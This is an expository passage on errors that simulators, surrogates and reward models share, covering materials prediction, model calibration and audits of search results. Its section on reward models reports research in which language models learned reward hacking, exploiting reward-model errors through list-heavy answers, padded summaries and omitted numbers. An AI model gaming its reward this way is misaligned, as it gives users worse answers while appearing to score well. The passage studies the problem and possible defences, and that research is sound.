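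*UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) compared potentials with measurements on about 1,500 minerals and found that even the best had density errors above the 2% to 3% that practical use allows. Two potentials with much larger training sets had average errors of 5.3% and 6.9%. Errors were typically two to three times as large for minerals in which different elements share the same positions. The comparison does not show how much of the error comes from the potentials departing from DFT and how much comes from DFT itself, but testing against more DFT results could never have revealed DFT's own errors.

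This sharing of positions, called *compositional disorder*, is central to a dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes materials predicted by computer. In 2023 its developers reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets. They had chosen targets predicted to be stable or nearly stable in one large DFT database and cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds were new. They thought two thirds were probably known materials in which elements mix at random on positions that the prediction had assigned to one element each.

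The laboratory's developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, replied in *Author Correction* that a manual re-analysis confirmed 36 of 40 successes and left four inconclusive, after they removed one compound that was in the training data by mistake. They explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that the corrected count also includes partially disordered versions of a target. A success by this standard therefore does not show that the predicted ordered crystal formed.

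The cross-check between databases could not have settled the matter, because such databases list energies computed for perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero. At high temperatures, entropy favours mixing, so a disordered material can be more stable than the ordered one. If the calculation leaves out the disordered material, the ordered crystal looks more stable than it is. About half of the entries in the main database of experimentally determined inorganic crystals contain some disorder.

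Di Gianluca and colleagues ran a stricter test by melting together the ingredients of 34 compounds listed in three DFT databases as stable or nearly stable. Only eight formed a predicted structure or a close alternative with the same composition, and three of those were already known. Ten gave disordered versions, though for three the X-ray data could not rule out the predicted order. The other 16 mostly separated into several substances or gave unidentifiable results.

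The databases also disagreed on 14 of the 31 targets listed in more than one, which were stable in one database and unstable in another. Comparing the databases' energy values with the outcomes shows that agreement helped. Of the 13 targets that every listing database rated stable, six formed, compared with two of the 14 on which the databases disagreed. But seven of the 13 still failed, and the samples are small.

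Di Gianluca and colleagues got more useful information by estimating each compound's probability of disorder, using a classifier that other researchers had trained on known compounds. None of the 14 targets with a probability above 50% formed. Eleven targets had a probability below 20%, were stable in one of the databases and passed a check that small vibrations would not break up the crystal. Eight of these formed, and none of the other 23 targets did. The researchers chose these criteria after seeing the results, so the filter will probably do worse on new compounds.

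### Reward models

Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, a form of model exploitation usually called reward hacking. One defence is an ensemble of reward models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how far this defence works with the much smaller models of the time. They trained five base models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. They built ensembles of five reward models that came either from five different base models or from the same one. When the reward models picked the best of many candidate summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the original language model in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one base model,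 and 90% with an ensemble from five. Averaging removed some of the errors that the members did not share, and removed more when the members came from different base models.

Training against an ensemble of reward models did not remove the errors that all its members shared. In a chat task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data were in list form. After training, the language model used lists in about 50% of its answers. In a summarization task, the summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the source. In a third task, training for factual accuracy produced short summaries that left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so disagreement could not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the answers far from the reward models' data, where all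 the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

A more accurate model trained on the same data was not a fully reliable check either. The researchers evaluated the results with a much larger reward model, which predicted human preferences between summaries correctly 79.5% of the time, against 71.4% for the best of the smaller ones. They also used a separate language model that had never seen the preference data. It detected more reward hacking than the large reward model, probably because it shared fewer errors with the models that had guided the training.

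*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes large ensembles of reward models drawn independently from one training process. A language model is optimized as well as possible against the ensemble's average, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. As the number n of reward models grows, the real quality of the language model's answers approaches the quality it would reach with the average of all the reward models the process could produce, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the limit, the ensemble removes reward hacking if that overall average is unbiased, but otherwise a larger ensemble only brings the language model closer to the result of optimizing for the bias.

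Afrin and Shihab measured how much independent information newer judges provide. Four judges from three model families provided only about as much as 1.5 independent judges would. With 32 candidate answers per question, using all four judges instead of one reduced how much the scores overstated the winner's quality by 33% for one answer-writing model and 46% for another. But the quality gap between the winner and the best candidate shrank by only 10% and 16%. Their judges were fairly small, but they cite Kohli's similar finding that nine leading language models from seven families provided about two independent votes.

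In another experiment, Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, with an answer key to show which answers were correct. Choosing by the judges' average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than using a single judge, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Penalizing disagreement between the judges raised the share to 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. A method that tries to estimate shared errors from the scores, using assumptions about the errors' structure, reached 9.2%.

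The figure of 1.5 independent judges could be too low. Without an answer key, Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another language-model judge, and they prove that random error in such a reference cannot be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. Two references with independent errors would solve this problem, but independence is hard to establish. The rankings from two reference judges they tried had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. Even with the answer key as one of the references, 80 pairs of answers were too few for a useful bound on the search error, and they estimate that they would need about 100,000 pairs.

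## Measuring the remaining error with a few real trials

Comparing two simulators can't reveal an error they share, so an engineer eventually has to test plans on the real system. A real trial of plan x measures the expensive model's reality gap at x, f_H(x) − f(x). Trials are slow and can break hardware, so an engineer may manage only eight or sixty, while a search scores thousands of plans. The engineer therefore has to decide which plans to test and how far the results apply to the rest.

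### A discrepancy term for reality

In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), Kennedy and O'Hagan describe a measurement y of plan x as

y = ρ f_H(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

The formula resembles their earlier one for two simulators, except that reality replaces the more accurate simulator. The discrepancy term δ is still a Gaussian process, but it now represents the difference between the simulator and reality. If ρ is 1, the expensive simulator's reality gap is −δ(x).

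Measurement noise and *calibration parameters* complicate the comparison with reality. Calibration parameters, written θ, are physical quantities that the simulator needs as inputs but nobody can measure directly. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (Tuo and Wu, 2015) gives the example of spot welding, in which an electric current melts two metal sheets together. An engineer can set the current and the pressure but can't measure the electrical resistance between the sheets, and so has to estimate it, along with δ, from the finished welds.

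Kennedy and O'Hagan illustrated the method with data from a radiation release at Tomsk. *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity*, from an online textbook on surrogates, calls their framework the canonical approach to such problems.

Goh, Bingham and colleagues, in *Prediction and Computer Model Calibration Using Outputs From Multifidelity Simulators* (2013), combine cheap runs, expensive runs and measurements in one model:

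y = f_L(x, θ) + δ_H(x, θ) + δ_R(x) + noise

Here δ_H is the difference between the two simulators, and δ_R is the difference between the expensive simulator and reality. Apart from their signs, they are the inter-fidelity gap and the reality gap. Determining δ_R requires real measurements, while simulator runs are enough for δ_H.

On an invented problem with 40 cheap runs, 10 expensive runs and 3 measurements, the joint model consistently predicted new measurements better than models that used only one simulator. The model that used only the expensive simulator did worse than the one that used only the cheap simulator, because ten runs were too few to describe how the expensive simulator behaves.

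Goh and colleagues developed the method to predict how long a shock wave takes to come out of the far side of a thin beryllium disk hit by a laser. They had 365 runs of a one-dimensional simulator, 104 runs of a two-dimensional one and only eight laser shots. They left out one shot at a time and predicted it from the rest. The joint model's 95% intervals contained all eight results, while the two single-simulator models each missed one. This was an easy test, though, because the measurement error had a standard deviation of about 50 picoseconds. A 95% interval therefore had to be about 200 picoseconds wide, which is more than the whole spread of the measured times.

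The data narrowed down only one of the four calibration parameters, a scale factor for the laser's energy that only the cheap simulator uses. The 104 runs of the expensive simulator provided plenty of information about that parameter, but information about the other three had to come from the eight shots.

### How the parameters and the discrepancy trade off

More shots might have narrowed down the other parameters, as extra measurements did in the invented problem. But this isn't guaranteed, because θ and δ can compensate for each other, which statisticians call *confounding*. Suppose a plan really scores 10, and the simulator gives it 8 with one value of θ and 9 with another. Both values fit the measurement perfectly, the first with a discrepancy δ of 2 and the second with a δ of 1. Measuring more plans doesn't remove the ambiguity, because δ can be different for every plan.

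*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) summarizes a deliberately simple case that Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied in 2014. A machine turns effort x into work. The simulator assumes that the work is βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without friction. The true value of β is 0.65. The real machine loses a growing share of the effort to friction and produces only 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

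If an engineer ignores the discrepancy, they estimate β by fitting a straight line through the origin. The table shows the results, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Range of effort tested | β from 11 trials | β from 91 trials | β from unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

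With 91 trials at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the true value is more than six standard deviations from the estimate. Extra trials make the engineer more confident in a wrong estimate that depends on the efforts tested.

Adding δ as a Gaussian process with mean zero gives a much wider range for β. The range no longer narrows around a wrong value as data accumulate, but in this example it still excluded 0.65. We can see why by calculating the discrepancy that each value of β requires.

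| Effort x | Real work | δ if β = 0.65 | δ if β = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.18 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 2.17 | −0.43 | −0.11 |
| 20 | 6.5 | −6.5 | −4.9 |

Both columns reproduce reality exactly, but a Gaussian process with mean zero assigns a higher probability to small discrepancies than to large ones. For efforts up to 4, the required discrepancy is at most 0.11 with the wrong value of β and up to 0.43 with the true value. The fit therefore tends towards the wrong value.

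Knowledge about friction can distinguish between values of β that fit the data equally well. The work lost to friction is zero at zero effort and increases as effort grows. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan therefore required δ and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and δ to be falling at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. If δ is flat at the origin, β has to equal the slope of the real curve there, which is 0.65. O'Hagan concludes that better prior knowledge of the discrepancy improves the chance of estimating physical parameters correctly. An engineer with a complicated simulator may not have such knowledge, since anyone who understood the missing physics well could have put it in the simulator.

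Biologists face the same problem. In *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025) generated artificial data on cells growing in a dish until they ran out of room, then fitted a standard growth model that describes the effect of crowding slightly wrongly. The fits were excellent and the estimated growth rates were precise, but the estimates depended strongly on how many cells were in the dish at the start. A researcher who compared two dishes with different starting numbers would conclude that the cells differed, although they were identical.

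Browning and colleagues replaced the crowding term inside the growth equation with a Gaussian process, instead of adding a discrepancy to the equation's output. They fixed the term's value for an empty dish and for a full one, much like fixing the value of δ where effort is zero. The estimated growth rates became less precise but more accurate.

### Choosing a definition of the best parameter

If the measurements can't identify the true θ, a statistician can instead look for the θ that makes the simulator most accurate on average. Tuo and Wu define this as the θ that minimizes the average squared difference between the simulator and reality. They prove that a simplified version of Kennedy and O'Hagan's method generally converges to a different value, even when the trials fill the whole tested range and contain no noise.

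Tuo and Wu give an example with three versions of a simulator. Two had smooth errors with a typical size of about 3.2, and the third had a rapidly oscillating error with a typical size of 0.7. They compared the versions at 11 points, using a criterion where lower is better. The smooth versions scored 12.6 and 57.9, and the third scored 17,979, although it was by far the most accurate. The criterion measures how plausible an error is under the assumed Gaussian process, and a smooth Gaussian process gives rapid oscillations almost no probability. An engineer who used this criterion to choose among simulators could pick the worst one.

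One way to set the simulator's parameters θ is to fit a smooth curve to the measurements without using the simulator, then choose the θ that brings the simulator's output closest to that curve. This gives a single best value of θ but no direct measure of its uncertainty, which matters when there are only a few trials.

*Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models* (Plumlee, 2017) keeps the discrepancy term δ but restricts it. Its example is a ball falling through air, simulated without air resistance. No choice of starting speed and gravity makes the simulated path match the real one, so some discrepancy has to remain. Plumlee requires this discrepancy to be *orthogonal* to the effect of changing θ, which means that if we multiply δ at each plan by the amount the simulator's score changes per unit of θ, the products average to zero over the tested range. The discrepancy then can't absorb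 an error that a better θ would have removed.

For the simple machine, raising β by one unit raises the predicted work by x, so x δ(x) has to average to zero. With trials between 0.1 and 4, this happens only when β is about 0.57. The method thus gives a definite value for β, but that value is the best-fitting slope, not the machine's efficiency without friction. Tuo (2017), in *Adjustments to Computer Models via Projected Kernel Calibration*, builds a similar restriction into the Gaussian process's correlations. He proves that this fixes the convergence problem, and his method also has a Bayesian version that quantifies uncertainty.

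### Predictions inside and outside the tested range

An engineer who only wants to predict real scores can often live with a wrong θ, because δ makes up the difference. In O'Hagan's example, predictions of the work at x = 1.5 improved as data accumulated, even though the estimate of β did not. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, prove a general version of this. With trials that contain no noise, the prediction error at any plan in the tested region is at most

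C × h^v

if the trials are dense enough. Here h is the *fill distance*, the largest distance from any plan in the region to the nearest trial. The exponent v depends on how smooth the Gaussian process is, and C is a constant that depends on the size and smoothness of the simulator's error. If v is 2, halving the fill distance cuts the bound to a quarter. They also prove that predictions converge when the measurements are noisy, at a slower rate.

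The bound applies to the worst plan in the region, so in principle it holds even for a plan that an optimizer has chosen because of its error. But it is hard to make the fill distance small enough. Halving it takes about twice as many trials with one design variable, and about 2¹² = 4,096 times as many with 12, as in Forrester's racing-car wing.

The bound doesn't apply outside the tested region. The simulator predicts that more effort always produces more work, so an optimizer would choose the highest effort available. If that is 20 and the trials covered efforts only up to 4, the simulator with β = 0.57 predicts 11.4 units of work, but the machine produces 6.5. The discrepancy is −4.9, whereas in the tested range it never exceeded 0.12 in either direction. O'Hagan warns that prediction intervals far from the data may be too narrow even though they are wide. As with the gap between two simulators,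 the variance is capped by the discrepancies already measured, which were tiny here.

The same thing can happen with the four invented plans. Suppose an engineer tests A, B and D and finds that the expensive model overrates them by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, a typical error of about 0.3. The model scores plan C at 13.2, so an engineer who assumed a similar error for C would expect a real score close to 13. The real score is 4, which makes the error 9.2, about 30 times the typical error in the three trials.

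### Which plans to test

Real trials of plans on which the two models disagree can show which model is right. For plan B, the cheap model predicts 14 and the expensive one predicts 6, and the real score is 5.5. For plan D, they predict 9 and 12, and the real score is 11.8. After a few such trials, the engineer can reasonably prefer the expensive model's score whenever it is available. Each trial also measures the expensive model's remaining error, but only for the kind of plan on which the two models disagree.

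To find an error like plan C's, the engineer has to test high-scoring plans on which the models agree. It makes sense to start with the plan that the search is about to recommend. If the engineer tests plans in order of their expensive scores, C comes first and earns only 4, and D comes next and earns 11.8. The expensive model scores the other plans at 9.6 or less, so the engineer would probably stop after D, having found the best plan in two trials. If the engineer had instead chosen trials by the size of the gap between the models' scores, B would have come first, then D, and C last.

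This approach is slow if many of the best-scoring plans exploit an error that the simulators share. If 90% of them did, the engineer would need ten trials on average to find a plan that works. The failure rate may be high in some fields. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 13 compounds that were rated stable by every database that listed them, and seven failed to form. If we treat these compounds as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 25% to 81%.

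### How many trials are enough

Suppose an engineer wants evidence that failures are rare among high-scoring plans on which the models agree. The engineer defines a failure in advance, for instance a real score more than 1 point below the expensive model's score, and tests n plans drawn at random from this group. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^n

If the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of seeing no failures in 59 independent trials is 4.8%. The chance is even lower if the rate is higher, so after 59 trials without a failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. With 58 trials, the chance would be 5.1%, which is slightly too high.

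| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

For low failure rates, the number of trials without a failure needed to rule out a given rate with 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by that rate. Ten trials without a failure rule out only rates above 26%.

The engineer has to choose a column before starting. Suppose someone plans 59 trials, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 93. If the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of passing at either 59 or 93 trials is 7.5%, so the confidence drops from 95% to 92.5%. The trials also have to be independent. Sixty tests of the same gait, or of sixty nearly identical gaits, reveal very little about other gaits.

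The 59 trials bound the failure rate of a plan picked at random from the group, so the bound no longer applies if the optimizer then searches the group for the highest-scoring plan. Suppose the true failure rate is 4%, within the 5% bound, and the optimizer takes 100 plans from the group and picks the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of the 100 is a failing plan is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 98%. If failing plans get the highest scores because of their errors, as C does, the optimizer will pick a failing plan 98% of the time.

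### Auditing the search instead of the model

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, propose testing the plans that a search picks. In each round of their audit, the engineer draws a fresh pool of candidates, lets the model pick the best one, and runs a real trial on that pick. By the calculation above, if 59 picks from 59 separate pools all succeed, the engineer has 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of picks from such pools fail. A limit of 1% takes about 300 rounds, according to Ma and Zhao.

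Getting the same assurance from random candidates takes roughly 100 times as many trials if the pool contains 100 candidates and failing ones might always score highest. The failure rate among random candidates then has to be below about 0.05%, and showing this takes about 5,840 trials without a failure.

They tested the idea on three machine-learning tasks for which they knew the true result of every candidate. The largest was a choice among 15,625 neural-network designs. The models were surrogates that predicted how well each candidate would perform after training, and a real trial meant looking up the result of an actual training run. On one task, two surrogates built the same way overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates by more than the tolerance, so a random audit could not have distinguished them. But when each picked the best of 1,000 candidates, one never overrated its picks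 by that much and the other always did.

Ma and Zhao also tested a *conformal* bound, a standard statistical guarantee that uses a model's errors on random test cases to set a minimum for the true score. They set it so that at most 20% of candidates should fall below the minimum. The guarantee held for random candidates, but in the worst cases 99% of the candidates selected using the surrogate fell below the minimum. Minimums based on audits of the selected candidates failed at most 15% of the time, with the same number of real evaluations (120).

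An audit's guarantee holds only for the kind of search the audit imitates. If the best of 100 plans fails 4% of the time, the best of 10,000 could still fail 98% of the time, because it is chosen from 100 such picks and any one that fails could win. Retraining the model or changing the real system also ends the guarantee. Ma and Zhao, who call the result of an audit a licence, tested what happens when the task changes. They used 12 surrogates trained to predict accuracy on one set of images to choose designs for two other sets. A new audit of 120 evaluations produced a valid licence in all 24 cases.

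They also prove that a model's predictions cannot safely count as measurements when judging that model. In their example with two candidates, a search that accepts its own predictions as data certifies the wrong candidate every time, without running any real trials. Predictions can still suggest what to test next. Similarly, when two simulators agree on plan C, their agreement is a reason to test C but cannot replace the test.

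An audit saves work only if the engineer then uses the model many times. In a search for neural-network designs in the top 1%, using an audited surrogate to choose which designs to test took 25 times fewer real evaluations than testing designs at random. When the 120 evaluations for the audit and 200 for training the surrogate were included, the saving was 14-fold for a project that needed 100 such designs and 6-fold for one that needed 25. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that a smarter search without a surrogate would have narrowed the difference.

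Improving a model may require different real trials from auditing it. In another test, Ma and Zhao trained surrogates on candidates chosen in several ways. Reaching a given licence took 1,800 evaluations when they trained only on the surrogate's top-rated candidates, compared with 600 when they chose candidates at random. Choosing the top-rated candidates sometimes kept adding data around a misleading peak while the real peak stayed unexplored.

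### Good plans that the models underrate

Testing only the search's picks can reveal that a pick is worse than predicted, but not that the search missed a better plan because the models scored it too low. If both simulators scored plan D at 3, no search would recommend it and no audit of the picks would include it. Ma and Zhao prove that, to certify that a pick is close to the best candidate in its pool, any audit needs a number of evaluations that grows in proportion to the size of the pool. With pools of 100, a failure limit of 5% and 95% confidence, their own audit needs about 6,000 rounds with two evaluations each.

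*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a system that changes after its simulator is built. Suppose a shop stocks 10 units of a product each day because its simulator predicts a daily demand of 10. If demand rises to 20, the shop sells out every day, but its records still show 10 units sold, as the simulator predicted. Recalibrating the simulator from these records changes nothing, because they don't show how many units the shop would have sold with a larger order.

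If the advantage of the untried action rises by the same amount each day, the total loss grows with the square of the time. A daily rise of 0.01 points leads to a total loss of about 50 points after 100 days and 200 points after 200 days. The shop can detect a change in demand only by ordering more than its simulator recommends, and if demand has not changed, it loses money on the unsold stock.

Parikh and colleagues suggest limiting this loss with a budget. The operator of many shops randomly assigns order sizes in a sample of them for a period set in advance, while the others carry on as before. The operator first estimates the experiment's loss with the current simulator and runs the experiment only if the estimate is within the budget. The real loss can exceed the estimate if the simulator is wrong, and the paper bounds the excess in terms of the simulator's error.

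The study compared several strategies in a simulated fleet of vending machines. When unsold stock cost little, no strategy beat the original policy by more than a few percent. When unsold stock was expensive and demand shifted at only a few machines, recalibrating from ordinary sales did best. When demand shifted at many machines, limited experiments did best in most scenarios, but if the shift was very slow, a strategy that kept experimenting on every machine did better.

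Another way to choose trials is to search for the policy on which the simulator is most wrong, as Dann and colleagues do. This targets the largest errors, so it should improve a simulator faster than random tests. But trials chosen this way are not a random sample, so their failure rate can't be used to estimate how often the optimizer's picks would fail. Each correction also changes which plans the optimizer will pick, so the engineer would need to audit the corrected simulator with new trials.
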